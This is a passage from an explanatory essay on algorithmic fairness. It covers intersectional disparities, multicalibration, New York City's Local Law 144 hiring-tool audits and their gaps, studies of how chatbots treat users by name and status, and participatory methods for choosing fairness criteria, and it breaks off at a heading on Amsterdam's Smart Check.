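Kimberlé Crenshaw developed her idea of intersecting inequalities partly from American employment cases. Hoffmann explains that courts compared Black women with Black men in racial discrimination cases and with white women in sex discrimination cases. Black men have an advantage as men, and white women have one as white people, so an employer could treat Black women worse than anyone else and still win both kinds of case.

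The same thing can happen in an audit. Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply for jobs, and the employer rejects these numbers:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30 of 100 (30%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| White | 70 of 400 (17.5%) | 90 of 400 (22.5%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Total | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

An employer can satisfy equal opportunity exactly, both by race and by sex, while rejecting qualified Black women three times as often as qualified Black men. For example, it might reject 20% of qualified applicants in each of four groups (Black applicants, white applicants, women and men), but 30% of qualified Black women and 10% of qualified Black men. It would fail the four-fifths rule if an auditor applied the rule to combinations of race and sex, because its hiring rate for qualified Black women (70%) would be 78% of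 its rate for qualified Black men (90%).

The computer scientist Michael Kearns and his colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It can happen unintentionally. Ghosh and Wilson apply the term to the whole field because they worry that developers will make systems fairer to women in general while other marginalised people gain nothing.

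Laws can also have uneven effects of this kind. Tomasev and colleagues cite research that found US laws against employment discrimination raised gay men's hourly wages by 2.7% but reduced lesbian women's employment by 1.7%. Someone who measured only the average effect on gay people could have missed the harm to lesbians.

Checking combinations of race and sex is easy when each combination includes enough people, and New York City already requires it in audits of hiring software. Adding age, disability and religion soon makes the groups too small to compare reliably.

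### People who never enter the data

Suppose 1,000 people on each side of a city want a loan and would repay it. A lender takes applications only through a smartphone app. On the east side 800 of these people apply, but on the west side only 200 do, because fewer people there have a suitable phone. The lender approves 90% of the applicants from each side, so it satisfies equal opportunity. But of the 1,000 people on each side, 72% get a loan on the east side and 18% on the west side.

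An auditor could find this gap by comparing the applicants with a survey of the city's residents. The lender isn't responsible for who owns a phone, but it did decide to accept applications only through phones.

When Sambasivan and colleagues wrote in 2021, half of India's population had no internet access. Most of those people were women, lived in the countryside or were Adivasis, members of indigenous communities. Many of the experts the researchers interviewed said the country's mandatory Covid-19 contact-tracing app had excluded hundreds of millions of people.

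An app can affect people who don't use it. Some Indian apps map which areas are unsafe for women, and police use the results. Several experts worried that these apps relied on middle-class users, who tended to mark Muslim, Dalit and slum areas as dangerous. Residents who had never used the apps could then find more police on their streets.

Records can also attribute one person's behaviour to another. One researcher told Sambasivan and colleagues about women who took out loans in male relatives' names because they expected lenders to score women unfairly, and then repaid the loans themselves. The lender's data would credit the men with those repayments. In household surveys, men sometimes answered for women, and the interviewers recorded the answers as the women's own. A dataset with equal numbers of men and women could therefore contain little information about what the women thought.

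### Animals

Most work on fairness assumes that only people can be treated unfairly. Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues, including the philosopher Peter Singer, object to this assumption in *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022). They argue that animals that can feel pain have an interest in avoiding it, and that similar interests deserve equal consideration whatever the species. AI systems learn from images and text that treat the suffering of farmed animals as normal, and may help to reinforce that view.

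Hagendorff and colleagues accept that treating species differently can be justified, since different animals have different needs. Most of their examples compare farmed animals with pets, because a pig and a dog have similar capacities but people treat them very differently. They also admit that there is no consensus about animals comparable to the one that supports human rights. A language model that treats pigs as food accurately reflects what most people think.

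Fairness metrics can be applied to animals as well as people. A farm, for example, might use cameras to score pigs for signs of illness. If the farmer calls a vet only when treatment costs less than the pig will sell for, the threshold leaves out the pig's pain, much as a lender's threshold can leave out the harm a refusal does to the applicant. An auditor could calculate the false negative rate for sick pigs, or compare it with the rate for dogs in a similar system.

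Unfairness may not be the best word for what is wrong on a farm that neglects its animals, since they would suffer just as much if the farmer neglected every species equally. People can also object to cruelty without thinking that a pig's interests count as much as a person's.

*Speciesism in AI* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,003 statements written by a language model, more than half of them about animals raised for meat. A milder example of the kind of statement it covers is that some new boots are made of real buffalo hide and are very durable. The researchers asked models whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. Someone who sees nothing wrong with leather boots would dispute what counts as a good score on the moral question, so the benchmark also depends on a perspective. Animals can't settle the dispute by describing their experience or working out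 a standpoint, so somebody has to speak for them, and a farmer and an animal-rights campaigner would say different things.

### Where a list should stop

Adding a group to a fairness specification may harm that group. Critics of California's caste bill said it would single out South Asians, and a law that names caste may indeed encourage employers to wonder about the caste of every Indian applicant. But leaving caste out doesn't help a Dalit whose manager can already guess her caste from her surname. A specification can also include caste without requiring anyone to disclose it, because an auditor can test software with invented applicants.

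The other objection is that every list must leave something out. Even India's longer list causes disputes about who should benefit. A petitioner asked the Supreme Court to give poorer candidates priority within the groups that qualify for quotas. *Centre Opposes Income-Based Quota Benefits for SC/ST/OBC in SC* (ANI, 2026) reports that the government opposed this in August 2026. The government argued that discrimination against these groups came from historical and social disadvantage, not from low income, and that only Parliament could change the lists of castes and tribes.

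There is also a statistical reason to limit how many groups a specification covers. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons in a perfectly fair system at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look unfair. Trying to cover everyone would produce so many false alarms that an employer could dismiss the real ones.

Computer scientists have tried having an algorithm search for the groups so that no one has to list them. Kearns and colleagues proposed a method that checks fairness across a huge number of combinations of attributes. In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a related method, multicalibration, which requires scores to be approximately calibrated for every group in a large collection, including overlapping groups.

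Suppose a model gives 200 loan applicants a score of 0.8, and 160 of them repay, so the score is right on average. Fifty of the applicants are immigrants who rent their homes, and 45 of those 50 repay. Their repayment rate is 90%, so the algorithm raises their score to 0.9. Only 115 of the other 150 repay, so it lowers their score to about 0.77. It continues until every group in the collection has a repayment rate within a chosen tolerance of its score.

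This can change who gets a loan. The lender in the earlier credit example approves anyone whose chance of repayment is above 86%, so it would have rejected the 50 immigrants when they were scored at 80%, but it accepts them at 90%. The new scores are also more accurate, so the lender has a financial reason to use them, and nobody had to think of immigrant renters in advance.

Multicalibration does less for the other groups described here. The algorithm can only search for groups that the recorded data can define, so it can't look for gay applicants if nobody recorded their orientation. It has no data on people who never applied, and it needs enough members of each group to tell a real difference from chance. It also assumes the target variable is accurate, so it wouldn't correct a risk score for bias in the arrest records.

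Hoffmann regards Kearns's method as an improvement but doubts that it captures Crenshaw's idea. Crenshaw wanted to understand how institutions create and rank social categories, which is different from combining variables to see which groups are disadvantaged. The statistics give some support to this criticism. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so the 1,000 qualified applicants in the hiring example would average fewer than one per combination. Even with plenty of data, an auditor who tested every combination at the 5% level could expect about 51 false alarms in a fair system.

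An auditor therefore needs a reason to look at particular groups before she sees the results. That reason can come from the history of discrimination or from complaints by people who have used the system. The court cases Crenshaw analyzed would have given the auditor in the hiring example a reason to check Black women separately from the start.

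## What audits examine and who takes part in them

New York City chooses which groups auditors of hiring software must compare. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), which took effect in July 2023. *Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study of 16 people who work under the law, describes it as the first to create a system of independent audits for AI.

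### From applicants to an impact ratio

The employer has to arrange the audit, but it usually rents the software from a vendor, which may hold the data the auditor needs. In an example from the city's rules, a vendor collects records from several employers and passes them to the auditor. For each category of applicant, the auditor works out the selection rate, which is the share of applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor then calculates the impact ratio:

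impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category

If a tool selects 30% of women and 60% of men, the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of race, ethnicity and sex. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 can keep using the tool, although someone may sue the employer under other discrimination laws.

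The impact ratio compares selection rates, as statistical parity does, so an auditor can calculate it without knowing who could do the job. In the earlier hiring example, the employer hired 55% of east-side applicants and 26% of west-side applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.47. An auditor couldn't tell from that ratio that the employer had rejected qualified people from the west side twice as often as qualified people from the east side.

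Some tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each category that scores above the median for all applicants. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 are men, it interviews 16% of the men and 4% of the women. The ratio for interviews is 0.25, which the audit wouldn't show. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits* that employers set different thresholds for the same tool, so the published ratios may not describe outcomes for a particular employer's applicants.

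Auditors may also leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's own example, with 2,571 applicants and 23 impact ratios, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American and Alaska Native women. The tool selected 7 of these 17 women, for a ratio of 0.79. Since they are 0.7% of the applicants, an auditor could drop them, and every remaining ratio would satisfy the four-fifths rule. The exemption has a statistical reason, because one selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. Selecting one more of these women would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

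*Auditing Work* points out that the required categories don't include age, disability or religion. The city defines its categories as those that employers must report to the EEOC, which has voted to stop requiring those reports. If the requirement ends, it isn't clear which categories the city's auditors should use.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does so when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers rent the same software. One weights the software's score at 40% and the interview and references at 30% each. The other weights the interview at 40% and the score and references at 30% each. Only the first employer needs an audit, although a low score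 could keep an applicant from getting the job at either company.

Employers make this judgment themselves, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it. *Auditing Work* examines 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" condition because they expected employers to use it to exempt themselves. Industry groups wanted to keep it, and the city did. Labour organisations were not well represented among the commenters, and only a few comments described in detail what the rules would mean for job seekers.

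For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits as job seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates about an automated tool. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without an audit might not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its tool.

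Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. Most of the tools may select people from different groups at similar rates, but auditors told the researchers' colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. An employer may have a financial reason to withhold an audit, because a published ratio could help someone suing for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost much more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

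Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits from 44 reports and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This may be consistent with the earlier finding, because an audit with 23 ratios counts toward the 53% if only one of them is low. The result suggests that publishing audits doesn't by itself stop employers from using tools with large disparities.

### Missing and invented data

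Auditors often don't know the race or sex of everyone a tool assessed. In the city's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The tool also assessed 250 people whose race or sex was unknown, and the auditor left them out.

Suppose all 250 were Black. If the tool rejected all of them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170/640, or 27%, and the ratio would fall to 0.51. If it selected all of them, the rate would be 420/640, or 66%, which is 1.27 times the white rate. In general, if a tool selected s of the n known members of a group, and another x applicants whose group is unknown all belong to it, the group's true selection rate is between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

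Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits, 83% of which lacked race or sex data for some applicants. In the audits that reported how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that these applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28%.

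The rules also allow "test data" when an employer has too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that had used a random number function to invent applicants' scores. Such an audit reveals nothing about how the tool treats real people. They found test data of some kind in 16% of the audit reports they collected.

Even with real records, auditors have a good deal of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an auditor can exclude data from particular periods as long as the choice is public. One auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* said they could easily pick records that gave excellent results, but wouldn't. Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women, because about half the country's population is.

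City officials didn't catch many of these problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published in December 2025. DCWP had found one problem in the audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. DCWP also relied on complaints to learn about violations, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

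The Comptroller called enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", and DCWP agreed to make most of the recommended changes. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post for a consulting firm that conducts the bias audits the law requires, Timko and Schmidt advise employers to prepare for stronger enforcement.

### Whether the people at risk take part

Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor, one who did not help develop the tool and has no financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that this arrangement has compromised auditors in other fields. An auditor who wants more work has a reason to please the client, and rejected applicants have no say in whether the client rehires the auditor.

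The law expects applicants to read an audit and decide whether to apply, which is meant to pressure employers to use fairer tools. In *Null Compliance*, however, the students often couldn't find an audit even after clicking through an average of 19 pages. None of the reports explained its numbers well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

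*Auditing Work* found no evidence that candidates' outcomes strongly influenced the audits. One person who worked with employers said candidates' and companies' needs were so different that nobody should expect an auditor to satisfy both.

Auditors elsewhere don't seem to involve affected people much either. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) reports a survey of 152 people in the field, mostly in the United States and Europe. Of the 46 auditors who answered a question about involving the people most at risk of harm, 19 said it was critical. Only two linked to documents showing that they had done so. This may understate how often auditors involve these people, because some had signed confidentiality agreements.

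About 78% of the auditors surveyed checked a system's accuracy or fairness on sample data, while about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal. Age, race and sex were the only protected attributes that more than half of the auditors considered. Fifteen of 43 auditors reported that they wanted to talk to the people a system affected but couldn't reach them.

Meeting affected people doesn't guarantee that a company will act on what they say. An internal auditor at a social media company recalled design workshops that produced many sticky notes and a few small changes to products. The auditor added, "I've never seen any of that translate into model and into code". Eighty percent of auditors had also recommended changes of their own that the organisation didn't make.

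Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, which doesn't apply yet, will require public bodies and some private companies, including certain lenders and insurers, to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights. They will have to identify the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific harms it could cause them. They won't have to consult those groups, so a welfare office could complete its assessment without speaking to any claimants. A recital, which helps people interpret the Act but creates no duty of its own, suggests that organisations could involve the groups' representatives where appropriate.

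*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that Europe also needs audits by independent researchers and civil society groups. The organisations they examine don't pay them, so they can investigate harms that those organisations would prefer to ignore. ProPublica did this with COMPAS, but it needed public records, and employers rarely publish anything comparable.

### How a chatbot treats the person asking

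Most audits examine how a system treats the people it ranks or describes. A chatbot also affects the person using it. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to negotiate her salary and gets more timid advice than a man who asks the same question. Local Law 144 doesn't cover this, because no employer has used the chatbot to screen her.

OpenAI researchers Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) coined the term "first-person fairness" in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. It means fairness towards the user, while "third-person fairness" means fairness towards people whom a system ranks. They studied how users' names affected ChatGPT's replies. ChatGPT had access to these names in about 15% of chats at the time. The researchers sent the same requests under different names and had a language model judge whether the difference between two replies reflected a harmful stereotype.

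The replies also vary by chance, so the researchers had to allow for coincidences. One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the chatbot uses each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, they will get the reverse. Subtracting one rate from the other gives zero, which is correct because the name had no effect.

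If women get education projects 60% of the time and men 40%, the stereotyped pair appears in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of comparisons and the reverse in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so the net rate is 20%. Neither user could detect this difference from their own reply.

Eloundou and colleagues found that the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes in the models they tested was below 0.1% across a random sample of English requests. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2%. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of replies by gender or race. They also found that the later stages of training, which include human feedback, had reduced the biases by a factor of roughly 3 to 12.

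The language model's judgments agreed closely with people's on gender but less closely on race, so the results for race are less certain. OpenAI was also testing its own products on private conversations, so outsiders can repeat the method but can't check the exact results. A first-person test also doesn't measure effects on people other than the user. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of Lakisha, who uses a chatbot to write a reference for Emily, to whom the quality of the letter also matters.

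In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) propose a broader method called situated interaction auditing. An auditor keeps the request the same and varies what the chatbot can infer about the user. The clues can be names, writing style, dialect or direct statements such as "I am gay". The auditor then compares features of the replies, including tone, complexity and content.

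One audit tested three language models using Chilean names, which can suggest a person's social class as well as sex. Each request was written in Spanish and began with "My name is" and a name, followed by a question from one of nine areas of life. To study class, the researchers created 118 invented users by combining first names and surnames associated with high or low status.

Across all the areas together, the differences were small and mostly not significant. The clearest differences were in questions about employment:

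| Model | Replies about employment |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | More positive towards high-status names (d = 0.48), with more hedging towards low-status names (d = 0.23) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | More positive towards low-status names (d = 0.37) |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | No significant difference in tone, but more complex sentences for high-status names on one measure (d = 0.29) |

The letter d stands for the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.48 means the average reply to a high-status name was more positive than about 68% of replies to low-status names. An AI judge also rated GPT-4o mini's employment advice as more helpful when the user had a high-status name (d = 0.26), though its helpfulness ratings agreed only moderately with people's.

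Warm encouragement can be less useful than a blunt list of steps, so a positive tone isn't necessarily an advantage. Abeliuk and colleagues describe GPT-4o mini's manner towards low-status users as patronising, but this is their interpretation of word counts and sentence measures. They also tested many combinations of models, topics and measures without correcting for all of them together, so some significant results may be due to chance. Because two of the models favoured opposite groups, auditors can't infer from one chatbot how another treats its users.

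The study shows why a third-person audit isn't enough. A model could rate job applications identically whatever name was on them, and still give worse career advice to applicants with low-status surnames. Some of those people would then write weaker applications, and an auditor who looked only at the ratings would find nothing wrong.

### The case for narrow tests

Many auditors have practical reasons to prefer a narrow test. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports that Alex Vaughan of pymetrics, a company that makes hiring assessments, said very small groups cause problems with sample size. The company's chief executive, Frida Polli, worried that adjusting an algorithm to help a particular combination of race and sex might be illegal discrimination.

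A fixed formula also makes results comparable. Northpointe could answer ProPublica by choosing a different fairness measure, but an employer in New York can't replace the impact ratio with a measure that makes its tool look better. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran an auditing company, feared that a law requiring "audits" without defining them would attract dishonest firms. Cathy O'Neil, who ran another, feared that lawmakers would define audits too narrowly. Of their colleagues surveyed, 47% wanted the law to define an audit and 53% preferred standards and guidelines.

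Local Law 144 gives some support to both sides. Its formula let researchers compare results from 116 audits, which would have been hard if each audit had been a written discussion of fairness. But employers could still avoid scrutiny by deciding that the law didn't apply to them, relying on incomplete data or keeping the results to themselves. A narrow test is hard to evade only if the law also specifies who must take it and what data they must use.

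Wider tests would find more, at a price:

| Change to the audit | What it could reveal | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Add age, disability and religion | Disparities the current categories miss | More sensitive data, and larger samples for small groups |
| Compare error rates as well as selection rates | Whether the tool rejects more of one group's qualified applicants | Evidence about how well rejected applicants would have done the job |
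| Interview applicants and collect complaints | Humiliating tests, mistakes in records and failed appeals | Staff time, access to applicants and a way to compare very different reports |
| Test how chatbots treat their users | Worse or more patronising advice for some people | Names and dialects suited to each country, and people to check the ratings |

Error rates would be the hardest of these to add to a hiring audit, because an employer would have to hire some people it expected to fail, or find out how they did elsewhere. Complaints are easier to collect, particularly if users can investigate a system themselves with a tool like IndieLabel. An auditor could use complaints to decide what to measure, although the complaints themselves wouldn't provide a number for the city to enforce.

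Some improvements wouldn't expand what the audits test. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place and keep the old ones. This would make it harder for employers to hide unfavourable results, and it would cost much less than interviewing applicants. Critics who think audits delay larger reforms would still object that the city was only improving its record-keeping.

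With chatbots, it is harder to say what a regulator should enforce. A user who mentions that she is a senior consultant may want different career advice from someone looking for a first job, even if they ask the same question. Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge that current methods can't separate this kind of useful adjustment from a response to the user's status. A rule requiring identical replies to the same question would remove both.

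## Ways of choosing the perspective openly

New York City requires auditors to use one formula, the impact ratio, for every hiring tool, while ProPublica and Northpointe each chose the measure they preferred. In *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning*, Skirpan and Gorelick (2017) ask what gives anyone the authority to make such a choice. They object that any engineer with a dataset can build a definition of fairness into a system without giving the people it affects a chance to disagree. They propose that a system can be fair only if its makers justify their definition for that setting and the people affected can assent or dissent.

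Skirpan and Gorelick also think researchers had neglected whether it is fair to build a system at all. Their example is software that predicts mental health from social media posts. Researchers had treated such predictions as acceptable, but users objected strongly when Facebook was found to be classifying teenagers as feeling "insecure" or "worthless". Equal error rates wouldn't have resolved their objections. Who has the authority to decide matters less when nearly everyone shares the goal, as with finding tumours in medical scans, than when people dispute it, as with predicting who will reoffend.

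The main candidates for choosing the perspective are an imaginary impartial person, a set of parties whose interests somebody has written down, the affected people themselves, and anyone with veto power.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

The philosopher John Rawls suggested judging a society's rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", as if you didn't know which position you would be born into. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to algorithms. A developer imagines becoming one of the people a system decides about, without knowing which one, and picks the model she would prefer.

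To turn this into a number, they average bᵃ over everyone, where b is a person's benefit and a is between 0 and 1. A lower value of a means the developer worries more about ending up badly off. The sum of bᵃ gives the same ranking when the number of people is fixed.

Suppose one model gives two people benefits of 4 and 0, and another gives them 1.5 each. With a = 0.5, the sums are √4 + √0 = 2 and √1.5 + √1.5 = 2.45, so the developer chooses the equal model although its total benefit is smaller. With a = 0.9, the sums are 3.48 and 2.88, so she chooses the unequal one. Her choice changes at about a = 0.71. The veil doesn't determine how cautious she should be, so whoever sets a decides between the two models.

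Heidari and colleagues argue that their measure improves on measures of equality alone. In one of their examples, one model gives five people 0.8 each, while another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first is more equal, but four people do better under the second and the fifth loses only 0.02. With a = 0.5, their measure scores the second model higher, at 4.98 compared with 4.47.

The next step is to find the most accurate model that keeps this score above a chosen floor. In the experiments, a higher floor reduced accuracy but narrowed the gaps between groups in false positive and false negative rates.

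The definition of benefit can still bring back the decision-maker's perspective, because it measures how much better or worse the system treats people than they "deserve", and the target variable determines what they deserve. One version sets the benefit, b, to the predicted value minus the actual value, plus 1. If the hospital that predicted costs had used this formula, a very sick patient with a small bill would have received a benefit of 1 whenever the algorithm predicted her bill correctly, and the developer would have concluded that she got what she deserved.

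The developer also imagines herself only as a decision subject, which leaves out defendants' relatives and possible crime victims. And she has to imagine lives she may know little about. If she has never heard of savings circles, she won't wonder what it is like to have a repayment record that no bank can see.

The formula resolves conflicts between groups' interests by arithmetic, regardless of who receives which benefit. This prevents favouritism. But Hellman thinks courts should avoid compounding earlier injustices, and would probably object that it matters whether the person who loses belongs to a group society has already mistreated.

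### Writing down each party's interests

Gupta and colleagues' "First-See-Then-Design" model gives the lender, the applicants and a social planner separate utility functions, without requiring anyone to be impartial. The method starts with these interests and shows people which policies are possible before they choose one. Kasy and Abebe's welfare weights work in the opposite direction, from a policy to the interests it favours.

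For the German credit data, the applicants' utilities are:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Loan granted | +10 | −5 |
| Loan refused | −1 | 0 |

An applicant who would repay with probability p can expect 10p − 5(1 − p) from a loan and −p from a refusal. By these numbers, she is better off with the loan whenever p is above 5/16, or about 31%. The lender in the earlier credit example approves only people above 86%, so it would refuse applicants between 31% and 86% even though they would be better off with the loan. Below 31%, a refusal is better for both the applicant and the lender.

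An egalitarian planner, who wants the smallest gap between groups, would prefer average utilities of 2 and 2 to averages of 3 and 5. A Rawlsian planner, who looks only at the worst-off group, would prefer 3 and 5.

Gupta and colleagues first train a model to predict repayment. They then try 100 thresholds, with different amounts of randomness, and discard any decision rule if another rule is better for the lender or the planner and worse for neither. The remaining rules form a Pareto front. A lender and a regulator could use it together to see how much profit the lender would give up for each improvement in fairness.

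Some of these rules use a kind of lottery for applicants near the threshold. To see why that could help, suppose one rule gives men an average utility of 6 and women 4, and another does the reverse. If the lender tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which rule to use, both groups can expect an average of 5, and the lender can expect the average of its profits under the two rules. But two identical applicants may get different answers, and the lender would have to explain this to the one it refused.

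Across five datasets on lending, hiring and medical care, randomness mostly helped the egalitarian planner and made little difference to the Rawlsian one. The benefit didn't always carry over to new cases. With one rule for both sexes in the German data, randomness raised a measure of the available trade-offs (the ideal is 1) from 0.18 to 0.35 on the data used to select the rules, but only from 0.29 to 0.31 on other applicants from the same dataset.

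Gupta and colleagues took the utilities from earlier research, and no applicant chose them. They describe the values as illustrations, not recommendations. If an applicant thought being refused a loan while creditworthy was as bad as receiving one was good, the utility of that refusal would change from −1 to −10, and she would want the loan whenever her probability of being creditworthy was above 20%, instead of 31%. The researchers acknowledge that people may dispute these numbers and suggest involving those people in setting them.

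They also want the parties to choose a policy jointly, but they don't say how. A lender that owns the software could just pick the most profitable point on the Pareto front. Group averages can hide conflicts within a group, such as the one between the qualified west-side applicants an employer hired and those it rejected.

### Asking the people affected

WeBuildAI, a 2019 project on distributing donated food, let participants shape its algorithm. *The Right to AI* (2025) describes the project's workshops and cites it as evidence that people are more willing to trust AI when they understand how and why it uses data. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains that the project modeled each participant's preferences to rank the options, then combined the rankings with the Borda rule. This rule gives an option more points the higher it appears in each ranking.

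Suppose five people rank three charities, with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. Three of them are drivers, who put the nearest charity first and the farthest last. The other two work for charities and rank by need, which happens to give the opposite order.

| | Nearest charity | Middle charity | Farthest charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three drivers and two charity workers | 6 | 5 | 4 |
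| Two drivers and three charity workers | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Nobody changed their mind between the two rows. Whoever sent out the invitations decided which charity would get the food.

One approach is to guarantee everyone an equal say. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, argue that people value having a voice as well as a good outcome. They recall a woman who left traffic court angry because the judge never heard her evidence, even though the court had dismissed her case. In their model, each of N people controls 1/N of the probability of choosing an option, and must give it to their favourite.

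In one of their examples, two people benefit only from option A and a third benefits only from option B. Different ideas of fairness then lead to different policies:

| Aim | Chance of A | Expected benefit of the first two people, each | Expected benefit of the third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal outcomes | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Equal say | 67% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Greatest total benefit | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

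Caiata and colleagues prove that such aims are incompatible in general, so people must still choose between them even if a vote is run perfectly. Their own rule also excludes compromise. Suppose two people want different things, each worth 1 to one of them and nothing to the other, and a third option is worth 0.9 to both. Giving them an equal say amounts to tossing a coin between their first choices, which is worth 0.5 to each, and the third option is never chosen. The researchers accept this drawback in order to represent people's real preferences, but most committees would surely take the compromise.

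Whether people have an equal say also depends on who is consulted, and organisations often consult people who know the affected group instead of its members. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) held three workshops at Kiva, a nonprofit through which 2.1 million people have lent small sums to borrowers in 79 countries. Kiva recommends loans to lenders, which affects who gets funded. Nine employees from five departments took part in the workshops, each totalling two hours.

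The employees raised concerns that error rates would not measure. One thought that a borrower with a clear, smiling photograph would have an unfair advantage. Another suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the website, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. A third worried about "playing God" by telling lenders which borrowers deserved help most.

When the researchers asked each group for three indicators of fairness, the most popular choices were the funding rates of loans about to expire or nearly funded, and how many lenders Kiva converted into regular users. Employees reasoned that returning lenders would fund more borrowers. That may be true, but the number of returning lenders doesn't show which borrowers benefit. If Kiva recommended more of the loans that lenders already liked, it might fund 850 of 1,000 loans instead of 800. But a borrower from a less familiar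 country might not call this fairer if the number of loans funded there fell from 50 to 20.

No borrowers or lenders took part. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues explain that they had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and that recruiting borrowers around the world would raise practical, linguistic and ethical problems. The workshops produced a list of proposed indicators, which the researchers plan to put on a dashboard for Kiva's employees, who will still decide what to do about them.

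Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool in 2016 to score families when someone reports suspected child maltreatment. Official documents describe early sessions with "key external stakeholders", whom *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) identifies as agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Researchers separately asked affected families for their views, but the official documents don't record that the county considered those views, even to reject them.

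Advocates may represent families well, and a parent under investigation may not want to attend a meeting with the investigating agency. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), researchers who studied a municipal system chose ombudsmen and civil society groups for their understanding of how such systems affect citizens. But if a family never learns what an advocate said, it can't correct an advocate who misunderstands its situation.

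Consulting people directly doesn't give them control. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* describes a way for many people to contribute parts of an AI system, but its researchers say they assembled and ran the systems themselves. Mona Sloane and other critics warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation takes credit for involving people without giving them much power. *The Right to AI* adds that people may tire of repeated consultations that change nothing.

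Workers have more control when they run the tool. *Power to the People?* (2022) gives the example of Turkopticon, which lets workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk evaluate the people who hire them. Workers can warn one another about a bad employer without being invited to a workshop, though they still can't change how Amazon's software treats them.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

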